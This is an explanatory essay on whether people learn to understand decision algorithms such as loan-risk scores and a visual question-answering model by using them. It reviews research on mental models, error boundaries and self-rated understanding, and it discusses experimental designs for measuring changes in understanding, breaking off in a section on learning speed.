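# Does Using a Decision Algorithm Help People Understand It?

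## What does it mean to understand a decision algorithm?

A decision algorithm is a computer procedure whose output (a score, label, recommendation or answer) a person uses in making a decision. Hospitals use these algorithms to predict which patients will soon return, courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to predict whether a borrower will repay. The doctor, judge or loan officer who receives the output rarely built the algorithm and often cannot look inside it. But they see its output in many cases, and sometimes find out later whether it was right. How well they come to understand the algorithm this way depends partly on what counts as understanding.

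Suppose a loan officer works with such a system for a year and sees perhaps two thousand scores. For each applicant, she sees a form with details such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, beside a score for the risk of default (failure to repay). Scores above a cut-off carry a "high risk" flag, which she may follow or override. What might she have learned by the end of the year?

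### Mechanism, behaviour and error boundary

Someone who understands a decision algorithm might know its mechanism, meaning which inputs count and how the algorithm combines them. She might know its behaviour, and so can predict a new applicant's score. Or she might know its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn against confusing the error boundary with the decision boundary, which separates the applicants the algorithm flags from those it passes. They add that knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it errs.

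*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) puts this into notation. For an applicant x, f(x) is the truth (default or repayment), g(x) is the algorithm's label, and z(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree. A person has her own approximation of each function and understands the function to the extent that her approximation matches it. The scheme needs the cut-off that turns scores into labels, because a score alone is hard to call wrong about one person. If an applicant with a 20% risk score defaults, the score may still have been right. Without a cut-off, errors show only in groups, for instance if 40% of seasonal workers with a score of 20% default.

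Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system and what it will do a mental model. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that people form these models of whatever they deal with and keep revising them until they get workable results. People use them to predict what the system will do. The models have to be functional, but in Norman's experience they are usually not accurate.

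Chen and colleagues do not treat mechanism as a separate category. They include knowledge of which inputs matter under knowledge of g, and there is a case for doing so, since anyone who had the complete mechanism could in principle work out every output. In practice, a person can know the mechanism and still be unable to predict the outputs. If the bank gives the officer the whole formula, with forty inputs and a weight for each, she knows the mechanism but cannot say what the next applicant will score, because she cannot do forty multiplications in her head. Norman observed more generally that people have very little ability to "run" their models.

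A person can also predict an algorithm's output well without knowing what it uses. The officer may notice that renters score badly and predict on that basis, although the formula has no entry for renting and responds to years at the current address, which tend to be fewer for renters. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in an experiment with 200 people. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would label curves on a chart. A heatmap on each curve highlighted the stretch that had supposedly decided the label, and during 20 training trials participants saw the AI's label after each guess. Some predicted accurately in the test but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Even among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 named the right feature, though some of the others may have known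 more than they could put into words. The experiment is relevant to the difference between predicting an algorithm's output and knowing what it uses, but it provides little evidence about use alone because all participants had explanations as well as practice.

People can also know how an algorithm works without knowing when it is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge five fictional credit decisions, three of them wrong. A control group saw which data the algorithm had available. Another group saw which inputs counted, in which direction, and the exact decision rule. About 85% of the people shown the rule correctly identified the most important input, compared with 67% of the control group. But in one of the wrong decisions, the algorithm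 had rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone, and only about 59% of the people shown the rule challenged it, compared with 77% of the control group. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, when they should have asked whether the rule itself was sound. Participants saw explanations over only five cases, far less exposure than a year of using an algorithm at work, though it is hard to see why a year would make knowing how it works the same as knowing when it is wrong.

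Bansal and colleagues built a game in which people could learn only an AI's error boundary. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to recognise a defect or guess what Marvin would answer. They could learn when to distrust Marvin from the money they won or lost after each round. One player, whose log the researchers published, made most of her mistakes before round 45 and eventually worked out that Marvin failed on small circles, though she could not have learned why from the game.

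### Learning the algorithm and learning the task

Suppose a loan officer notices that applicants with short credit histories often get high risk scores. The officer may conclude that the algorithm penalises short histories, or that people with short histories tend to default. The first conclusion is about the algorithm and the second is about borrowers, and either can be true without the other. An officer who confuses them will treat a pattern in the algorithm's scores as a fact about borrowers.

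Chen and colleagues point out that loan officers mainly need to understand the task, which is predicting who will repay. Loan applicants may care more about the algorithm's rule and its errors, since they may want to appeal. Officers can have much to learn about the task. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) recounts a case from the 1980s in which loan officers at American Express in the UK were right about fewer than half of "borderline" applicants, while a decision tree, which asks a series of simple questions, classified 70% of them correctly. An officer who learned to classify applicants as the tree did would have made better loans. She might still not have known where the tree went wrong, in which case judging her understanding of the tree by the quality of her loans would have overestimated it.

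Knowledge of the task is one way to find the error boundary. With only two possible answers, an officer who knew who would repay could spot every error by comparing the flag with what she knew, even if she knew nothing about the algorithm. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of an engineer whose AI system reports an anomaly in a factory because the temperature dropped suddenly and then rose slowly. She recognises the pattern of a window opened in winter and dismisses the alarm. They say such a person needs three mental models: of the domain, of how the AI system processes information, and of where her own abilities exceed or fall short of the system's. They also worry that a user's models may gradually come to match the AI system's. An officer whose models changed in this way would lose the independent view that let her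 catch errors.

### Feeling, knowledge and trust

When the officer rates in December how well she understands the scores, she reports her perceived understanding. Her actual understanding is what she can show on a test with right answers, and the understanding gap is the difference between the two. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) takes from education research the idea that understanding is transfer, the ability to use what one knows on new problems. By that standard, the officer has to apply what she knows to applicants she has not met, and remembering last spring's scores does not count as understanding. The paper also lists "not knowing that we do not understand" as a barrier to understanding. A well-known form of this is the illusion of explanatory depth, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes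 as people's belief that they know how bicycles or zippers work until someone asks for the details.

People's ratings of their own understanding are hard to interpret. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people rated their understanding of an algorithmic system on a five-point scale before and after they received explanations. The ratings were high overall, but participants meant different things by high understanding, and a change in the rating did not necessarily go with a change in confidence about the decision. A four out of five from the loan officer could mean that she knows which inputs count, or only that no score has surprised her lately. The understanding gap is therefore not simply the difference between a rating and a test score, because the two may measure different things. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with test scores only in the group whose explanations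 were fully correct.

Trust and reliance are both distinct from understanding. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they trusted the AI, and measured reliance separately by how often people agreed with its suggestion and how often they switched to it. They also measured overreliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions. Our officer might follow every flag because her manager counts overrides, or like the software because it gets her home by five. We can't infer from either whether she understands it. The pattern of her reliance is more informative than the amount. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often take following the right flags and overriding the wrong ones as a sign that a person knows the error boundary, but our officer could also do this because she is a good judge of borrowers.

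### What use supplies and what it withholds

Using the algorithm here means working through cases with its output in view. The officer sees many inputs and outputs this way. Sometimes she also gets outcome feedback, meaning that she learns after a case what the right answer was or whether the algorithm was right. In Marvin's game, this feedback came immediately in every round. In lending, it comes much later and less often.

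The bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats this as a case of "selective labels", where earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the lending company LendingClub rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012 (86%), leaving no repayment to observe for them. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 defaulted. A loan officer can therefore discover that the algorithm passed someone who then defaulted, but not that it flagged someone who would have repaid, unless she overrode the flag, which she does for applicants who already looked good to her. Nor can she assume that rejected applicants are like approved ones. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) cautions that a credit score's performance among approved applicants may not carry over to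 all applicants, and estimates the missing risk partly from how people repaid other kinds of credit, using data that a loan officer does not have at hand.

When people do learn how a decision turned out, they learn it late. The loan officer may have forgotten an application form long before the three-year loan she approved goes bad. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described a similar problem with his own refrigerator. It had one control labelled for the freezer and another for fresh food, but the two interacted, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle. By the time he could see the result of a change, he had forgotten what he had done, and he judged the controls almost impossible to work out without a description of the mechanism.

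Using an algorithm also does not reveal its inner workings. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) observe in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* that many modern systems are black boxes, and people cannot see how or why they produced a prediction. And a user sees outputs only for the people who apply. If no farmer ever comes to her branch, a year of scores will not show her how the algorithm treats farmers.

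Holstein and Satzger propose a source of information for each of their three mental models: context about the data for the model of the domain, some view of the AI system's reasoning for the model of how it processes information, and performance feedback for the model of who is better at what. They derive these proposals from theory and have not tested them. If they are right, a year of bare scores and patchy repayment records gives the officer little information for developing at least the last two models. They add that feedback from a small or unrepresentative sample could produce unwarranted confidence. The repayment record is such a sample because it covers only approved borrowers.

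### Two expectations

One might expect people to learn about an algorithm by using it, as they do with any tool. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) says that users develop a sense of a system's accuracy through experience. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who, after a year with a system that predicts hospital readmissions, has a clear idea that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so what she learned misleads her. The example is hypothetical, but it assumes that the year of use taught her something true about the original system.

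The opposite expectation is that familiarity only makes people feel that they understand. Norman's early observations lend this some support. He watched people who were reasonably experienced with their pocket calculators press the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit took little effort and worked on every calculator, so nothing corrected the belief behind it. If a mental model only has to be workable, then a year without trouble shows that the officer's model is good enough for her job, not that it is correct. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* similarly distinguish functional models, which serve for everyday use, from structural models, which are difficult to acquire from use alone. The error boundary may also be hard to learn. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) points out that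 even when the system shows its confidence in each case, a user would have to extract explicit knowledge from repeated experience.

Familiarity does not reliably produce a feeling of understanding, though. Norman's calculator users did not trust their own understanding of the machines. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) studied people who used an AI assistant to find stalled blood vessels in videos. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure that they had a good understanding of how the assistant made decisions, and the same share gave those answers about the types of errors it made. Different groups had used differently tuned versions of the assistant, yet across versions 62% of users thought it erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels. Most users had learned little about the assistant's errors, and most did not claim to understand them well.

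## How can a change in understanding be measured?

A researcher could test the loan officer in January and again in December to find out what she learned from a year of using the scores. The result would depend heavily on the test, because a question about which inputs count can miss everything she has learned about errors, and vice versa. It would also depend on whatever else changed her answers between the two dates.

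### Rating one's own understanding

The easiest method is to ask people to rate their own understanding. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to respond to the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a rating measures perceived understanding. It doesn't show whether a person knows the mechanism, the behaviour or the error boundary, though the statement can be worded to focus on one of them ("I know which applicants it gets wrong").

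The numbers on the scale have no fixed meaning. A retired participant in *Information That Matters* justified a high rating by saying that the media talked a lot about artificial intelligence, mostly at night. Researchers can reduce this problem by labelling points on the scale with descriptions. On a seven-point scale for the bank, 1 might be labelled "I could not name anything the score depends on", 4 "I can name the main inputs and say which way each one moves the score", and 7 "I could work out a new applicant's score". Two officers who choose 4 then mean roughly the same thing. But the rating doesn't test whether an officer who chooses 7 can work out a score. An officer who predicts scores well without knowing the inputs also has no obvious place on the scale.

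People's ratings of their own understanding can also be similar when their test scores differ. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, tested how well 286 people understood the trade-offs in an algorithm that predicts reoffending, for example that fewer false alarms mean more missed reoffenders. People without any aid answered 37% of the trade-off questions correctly, while those with an interactive display answered 56% or 66% correctly, depending on its format. Yet all three groups rated their understanding at about 5.3 to 5.5 out of 7, with no significant difference. The people with a display explored it rather than working through cases, and they could consult it while answering, so some of their higher scores may reflect looking things up.

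### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the algorithm's output. They might be asked, "This applicant earns £31,000, has two loans and has spent three years in her job. Will the algorithm flag her as high risk?" This tests whether they know how the algorithm behaves. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) treats such predictions as one measure of how good a user's mental model is. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, call the method a quick window into mental models. They want researchers to justify their choice of cases, and to collect a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. The choice matters because anyone can guess what a credit algorithm will do with an applicant who has no income and three unpaid loans.

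The main weakness of forward simulation tests is that people can predict an accurate algorithm by knowing the task. If the algorithm labels 90% of applicants correctly, an officer who knew which applicants would default could predict 90% of its labels without knowing anything else about it. In one experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 183 people saw 24 photographs of meals, along with each meal's true fat content and an explanation from a simulated AI. They had to predict whether the AI would decide that the fat exceeded a given share. Participants predicted 64% of the decisions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the AI was right about 75% of the meals, so a participant could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answer every time. When the AI's explanation was wrong, participants predicted its decision correctly only about 40% of the time.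 A good forward simulation test therefore needs many cases in which the algorithm's answer differs from the truth or from common sense.

A related format asks people to choose among cases, as in "Which of these three applicants will get the lowest risk score?" This also tests knowledge of the algorithm's behaviour, but only of how it ranks people, and a blind guess is right a third of the time. People can often answer from ordinary beliefs about borrowers, since most would pick the applicant with the highest income without ever having seen a score. Researchers in a laboratory can prevent this by calling an input "Attribute 1" both during use and in the test, but a bank can hardly hide the names of the inputs from its loan officers for a year.

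Questions about the inputs themselves test knowledge of mechanism. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants first predicted an AI's decisions and then rated how far they agreed that each input (parchment colour, word count and year of creation) was relevant to those decisions. The equivalent question for the loan officer would be "Does the score depend on years at the current address?" The list has to include irrelevant inputs, because someone who says yes to every question will get all the relevant ones right. A perfect set of answers would show that the officer knows which inputs affect the score, but not whether she knows how much each one affects it.

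### Predicting the failures

Failure prediction tests whether people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. A loan officer, for example, sees a case with the algorithm's output and judges whether it is right: "The algorithm flagged this applicant as high risk. Will he default?" If the algorithm is right on 17 of 20 items, someone who always trusts it scores 17 without spotting a single error. Researchers can avoid this by scoring right and wrong outputs separately, or by including equal numbers of each. But equal numbers put an officer who has correctly learned that the algorithm is usually right at a disadvantage, because he will trust too many of the wrong outputs.

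A loan officer who is good at judging borrowers will also do well on this test, but she may have had that ability before she saw any of the algorithm's scores. To show that using the algorithm improved officers' judgment, a researcher has to compare those who used it with officers who judged just as many borrowers without it.

People can be asked to estimate the algorithm's overall accuracy with a single question: "Of the next 100 applicants, how many will the algorithm label correctly?" Their answers only partly measure how well they understand the error boundary, because they show how many errors people expect but not where people expect them. An officer who correctly answers 85 may still override flags that are correct. In lending, even the correct answer is uncertain, since nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

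### Explaining and betting

Researchers can also ask people to explain the algorithm in their own words. Schmude and colleagues gave 30 people an explanation of an Austrian algorithm that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants then had to say how it would handle a woman with care duties, and why it ranked a similar man without them higher. Questions like these mainly test whether people understand how the algorithm works, and the answers can expose a misconception that a yes/no item would hide. Open questions can also test whether people understand when the algorithm errs. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine when the system might give wrong answers or lead to bad decisions.

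Somebody then has to score the answers. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account into its parts and count how many of them appear in the user's account. Their example is a description of a car's cruise control with ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. The share that the user mentions suggests how complete her mental model is, but it also depends on how well she puts things into words. A car mechanic in the study by Schmude and colleagues said he had halfway understood the algorithm but did not know how to explain it. The study's coding scheme also could not always separate understanding of the algorithm from understanding of the public employment system.

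Paid tasks measure understanding without asking people to describe it. Suppose the officer earns £1 for accepting a correct flag, loses £2 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing if she sends the case for a manual check. If she thinks the flag has a probability p of being right, she expects to earn p − 2(1 − p) pounds by accepting it, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Her choices over many applicants then show where she thinks the error boundary lies. Marvin's assembly line, the game in which players won or lost money by trusting an AI, used the same idea. However, an officer who hates losing money will send more cases for checking than her beliefs justify, and she may accept a flag because of what she knows about the applicant.

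Researchers can also use payments to measure how much people think they know. Yu and colleagues paid 20 cents for each correct answer and 5 cents for each "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile only if a person thinks she has more than a 25% chance of being right, so "I don't know" indicates that she thinks her chance is no higher than that. She earns less if she underestimates her knowledge.

Different measures of understanding can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which the quality of people's diagrams of a system did not match their success at predicting its behaviour, and another study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, favour prediction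 tasks followed by interviews.

### When a test points the wrong way

Buçinca and colleagues argue that both forward simulation and ratings can mislead researchers about how well people will do in practice. In their meal experiment, participants predicted an AI's decisions using two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Predictions were equally accurate with both, and 62% of participants said they would rather work with the AI that showed photographs.

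In a second experiment, other people judged the fat content of the same meals themselves. Sixty-five of them received the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted the AI more when it gave lists. But when its recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. Neither the earlier prediction test nor people's ratings of how well they understood the recommendations showed a difference between the two kinds of explanation. The group of 65 is small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

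They suspect that attention explains the difference. Someone who has to predict an AI's output must study the AI, while someone who has to judge a meal can just accept the recommendation. This is a good reason not to use forward simulation to forecast how well people will decide, but a weaker objection to using it to find out what they know. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, concludes from the dispute that measures should fit the system's goals. In a study of use, it is sensible to let people make decisions with their usual level of attention and give them the prediction test only afterwards. Having to predict every output while they worked might teach them things that ordinary use would not.

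The evidence on ratings is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it mostly concerns trust and preference. Ratings of understanding did not reflect a difference in how many errors people caught, but the experiment did not test whether people overestimated their understanding.

### Why before and after is not enough

If the officer scores higher in December than in January, she may just have become better at taking the test. She has seen the format before, so she spends less time on the instructions, and she remembers some of the items. Replacing the items with new ones of equal difficulty keeps her from relying on memory, but she will still be familiar with the format.

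She may also have learned from the January test what to look for. An officer who is asked whether the score depends on years at the current address may notice addresses for the rest of the year. Mueller and colleagues point out that experimental procedures tacitly make participants explain the system to themselves, which is a way of learning. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 30% of the people who saw no display changed their trust in the algorithm after merely answering questions about it. That result concerns trust, but there is no obvious reason why answering questions would not change understanding too.

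Asking people to think aloud can affect a study's results. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to do so as they judged the meals, and eight preferred the photographs, the reverse of the online result for the same task. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. The difference could also come from who took part, since the group was small and mostly graduate students.

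Another problem with ratings is that people may change their idea of what the scale means. In *Information That Matters*, 23 people rated their understanding again after spending half an hour asking an examiner questions. Four ratings went up and six went down. One person said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The six whose ratings fell had probably discovered how much there was to know and now judged themselves by a higher standard. Shymanski mentions a study by Chromik and colleagues in which self-ratings also fell after users took a test of their mental models. A before-and-after comparison of ratings would count such people as having lost understanding.

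Using the algorithm is not the only thing that can change an officer's understanding over a year. The officer may also attend a course on credit risk, hear colleagues complain about the scores, or see a recession change who defaults. A study without a comparison group cannot separate the effects of these events from the effect of using the algorithm. The ideal comparison group takes both tests and handles the same applicants in between, so it learns as much about borrowers as the users do, but it never sees the scores. If half of each group skips the January test, the researcher can find out whether that test changed the December results.

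### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, two groups twice take a test of 20 yes/no questions of the form "Will the algorithm flag this applicant?" A person who guesses gets 10 right on average. One group uses the algorithm for a month between the tests, and the other does not use it. Both groups also rate their understanding from 1 to 7. These are the average results:

| | Users, before | Users, after | Retest only, before | Retest only, after |
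|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items right out of 20 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Score corrected for chance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Self-rating out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The second row removes the effect of guessing. With scores written as proportions, the formula is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

The users' first score of 11 out of 20 is 0.55, which gives (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. This is the share of items a person would have to know to get that score if she guessed the rest. Someone who knows two answers and tosses a coin for the other 18 gets 2 + 9 = 11 on average, and someone who knows six gets 6 + 7 = 13. So the users went from knowing about two answers to knowing about six, while the people who only retook the test went from about two to about four.

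The effect of using the algorithm is the users' change in score minus the other group's change: 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or two answers out of 20. The other half of the users' gain in score most likely came from taking the test twice.

Guessing alone can also easily move one person's score by two items in either direction, so an individual rise from 11 to 13 is very weak evidence of better understanding. A study would need well over a hundred people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in this example.

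The correction assumes that people who do not know an answer guess at random. An officer who wrongly believes that the algorithm punishes self-employment will do worse than random guessing on items about the self-employed, and her corrected score on those items will be negative. Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline. In the meal experiment, 64% correct becomes a corrected score of 0.28 against a 50% baseline, but −0.44 against the 75% that a participant could get by copying the truth. When items differ greatly in difficulty, an item-response model, which estimates each item's difficulty together with each person's knowledge, works better than a single correction.

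Use appears more beneficial when measured by the ratings. The users' average rose by 1.5 points and the other group's by 0.1, so use added 1.4 points. The scale runs from 1 to 7, a range of six points, so this gain is about 0.23 of the range. Subtracting the 0.10 gain in knowledge gives 0.13, but this difference doesn't necessarily mean that use widened the understanding gap by that amount.

That number has no clear meaning, because a 5 on the rating scale doesn't correspond to any particular number of correct items. Suppose the researchers had chosen easier items, which people learn quickly from use, and the corrected gain had been 0.40. The gap would then have shrunk by 0.17, even with the same people and the same feelings. Dividing each change by how much people differ on that measure doesn't solve the problem. It shows which measure changed more relative to the ordinary differences between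 people, but not whether anyone overestimates what she knows.

### Predicting one's own score

A better approach is to ask people to predict their test score. The researcher shows the officer a sample item, tells her that she would get about 10 of the 20 items right by flipping a coin, and asks how many she expects to get right. Perceived and actual understanding are then both measured as a number of correct items, so the researcher can subtract one from the other.

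Suppose the users in the example predict 12 in the first round and 17 in the second, while the people who only retake the test predict 12 and then 13. The users overestimated themselves by one item at first (12 − 11) and by four items later (17 − 13). The other group overestimated themselves by one item both times. Using the algorithm therefore widened the understanding gap by three items.

The officer should make her prediction before the test, because afterwards she can base it on how hard the items felt. A small payment for a close prediction gives her a reason to think about it. If she also states her confidence in each answer, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend for prediction tasks, the researcher can see where the overestimate comes from, for example, if her confidence is justified for salaried applicants but not for farmers.

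People may be poor at predicting their own scores. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people could not estimate their performance accurately, or in which the more confident people performed worse. The measure is meant to detect such poor predictions, so they don't count against it. However, it covers only the skills tested. An officer who knows how well she can predict the algorithm's flags may still be badly mistaken about how well she can spot its errors, so a study of both skills needs a predicted score for each.

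### Separating the effects of repeated use

A comparison of two dates also hides how people change along the way. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of an algorithm into parts that depend on a person's history with it. Take the decision that an officer makes at time t. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome of such decisions, where "past" is 1 if the officer saw the algorithm's output for every earlier decision and 0 if she never did, and "now" is 1 if she sees it for this one. The effects are then:

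- Immediate effect: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). It compares officers who see an output for the first time with officers who have never seen one.
- Habituation effect: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). All these officers see the output now, but only some are used to it.
- Skilling effect: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). Nobody sees the output now, but some officers had it until this decision.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the difference in Y between always having the algorithm and never having it.

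Suppose officers who have never used the algorithm make 60% of their decisions correctly. They reach 70% when they first use it and 66% after long use. When the bank takes it away from the experienced users, they fall to 57%. The immediate effect is then +10 points (70 − 60), the habituation effect −4 (66 − 70) and the skilling effect −3 (57 − 60). From the global effect of +6 (66 − 60) alone, the bank could not tell that the benefit was shrinking or that officers had become worse at working alone. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out why a benefit shrinks, because these measurements can't show whether people stopped questioning the algorithm or started ignoring it.

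The proposed design for estimating all the effects, called a stepped double wedge, staggers when people gain or lose the algorithm. The researcher randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout and some never to have it. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. With five decisions per person, there are ten possible schedules. At any point, the researcher can compare people who have just got the algorithm with, for example, people who have never had it or people who have had it all along. Because the groups are compared at the same point in time, general experience with the task or a change in the kind of applicants affects every group.

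Simpler designs can't measure all of this. If each person either always or never has the algorithm, the experiment measures the global effect but can't separate its parts. If the experiment randomizes whether the output appears in each case, the "unaided" decisions come from people who have already used the algorithm, and the aided ones come from people who have used it only some of the time. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and always seeing it eventually raises people's rate of agreement with it by 20 percentage points. By the paper's formula, a long experiment that shows the output in half of the cases would understate the global effect by about 6 points.

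A drawback of the staggered design is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. In simulations of people who gradually come to agree with the algorithm more, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only when there were enough decision-makers. It needed about 175 if exposure changed behaviour strongly, and about 3,700 if the change was slight.

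Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from January 2023 to June 2026. An AI tool searched for the trials and first extracted the data, and one of the two researchers checked and corrected the results. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made a median of 28 decisions each. Every trial included people who received the algorithm's help more than once, yet only 51 (19%) addressed how the algorithm's effect might change with repeated exposure or persist after its removal. The other 223 do not establish whether people changed as they used the algorithm.

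Wang and Baiocchi's design measures effects on the results of decisions, such as whether a patient recovers, rather than understanding of the algorithm. Extending it to understanding requires some changes. In forward simulation, nobody can see the output during the test because the output is the answer, so the relevant comparison is the one in the skilling effect, between people with and without past use who all work without the output. In failure prediction, everyone sees the output and judges whether it is right, so the relevant comparison is the one in the habituation effect.

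The timing would also have to change. Decisions produce outcomes at every step without extra work, but testing people at every step would teach them the test. A bank could instead randomly assign the month in which each officer starts using the algorithm, then test everyone once in December. The bank could then compare officers who had used it for one month with officers who had used it for eleven, and random assignment would make a baseline test in January unnecessary. To separate the effect of using the algorithm from the effect of outcome feedback, the bank would also have to let only some users learn how their cases turned out.

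The design makes two assumptions that may not hold in a real office. The first is that officers do not influence each other, but those who already have the algorithm may well discuss it with those who do not. If they do, the bank would have to put everyone in a branch on the same schedule. The second is that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which excludes any system that adapts to its user.

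## Do people learn to predict an algorithm by using it?

Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which people practise predicting an algorithm's output for about ten to forty minutes, nearly always with feedback after each guess. A loan officer rarely gets such feedback, so these experiments mainly test what people can learn under favourable conditions.

### Predicting answers about photographs

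Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of Vicki, their name for a model that answers questions about photographs. Vicki picks every answer from a list of 1,000 and has some quirks. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it may give the dominant colour of the whole picture.

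Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers did failure prediction, in which they judged whether Vicki's answer would be correct without seeing it. Others did a demanding kind of forward simulation and had to name Vicki's exact answer. During practice only, workers in the feedback groups learned after each guess whether Vicki had been right (in failure prediction) or what it had answered (in forward simulation). The comparison groups also went through 100 photographs, but without feedback.

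| Correct predictions in the test | Same answer every time | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vicki be right? | 58.29% | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| What will Vicki answer? | 31.43% | 21.27% | 51.11% |

The first column of figures gives the score a worker would get by always guessing that Vicki was right, or by always giving Vicki's most common answer to the question. Feedback raised scores by 13.09 percentage points in failure prediction and 29.84 in exact-answer prediction. In both tasks, workers who had feedback did much better than they could have by always giving the same answer.

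The workers had learned patterns in Vicki's answers. Vicki usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph shows. It tends to answer "daytime" to "What time is it?" rather than give a clock time, and it estimates the number of people from the general layout of a scene. Learning only the most common answer to each question would have raised a worker's accuracy from about 21% to 31%, a third of the gain. The other 20 points required some knowledge of which photographs led to which answers.

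Predicting Vicki's exact answers was a good test of whether people knew Vicki rather than the task, because the researchers paired questions with random photographs and most of the pairs did not fit together. For example, a worker might have to predict Vicki's answer to "What are the people doing?" for a picture with no people in it. Workers could not simply give the true answer to such a question, because it had none.

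The main limitation is that each worker saw only one question. A pattern is easy to spot over a hundred repetitions, and someone who has learned how Vicki answers a question about rain may be unable to predict its answer to one about umbrellas. The experiment therefore does not show whether anyone could predict Vicki's answer to a new question, as an ordinary user would have to. The groups were also small. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same work, reports that the comparison between feedback and no feedback involved only 28 people across the two tasks.

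In the preprint, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report trying to speed up learning by having some workers practise on sets of 4 to 16 photographs to which Vicki had given the same answer. These workers predicted 68.7% of the answers correctly during practice, compared with 49.3% for workers who saw one photograph at a time. But they did worse in the test, which used single photographs, scoring 41.6% compared with 51.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that looking for what a set had in common kept people from noticing patterns in individual images.

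Explanations did not help significantly in either task. The researchers tried three kinds: a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the parts of the image and question to which the model gave most weight, and a heatmap of the image produced by a different method. They tried them with feedback, without feedback, and during practice only. The confidence chart may have contained too little information. A simple rule based on Vicki's confidence in its top answer predicted its failures with 60% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing that Vicki was right. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

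### How quickly people learn

A single test after practice does not show how learning proceeds. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, notes that most studies report only average performance across trials. An average of 70% could come from people who scored 70% throughout or who improved from 50% to 90%.

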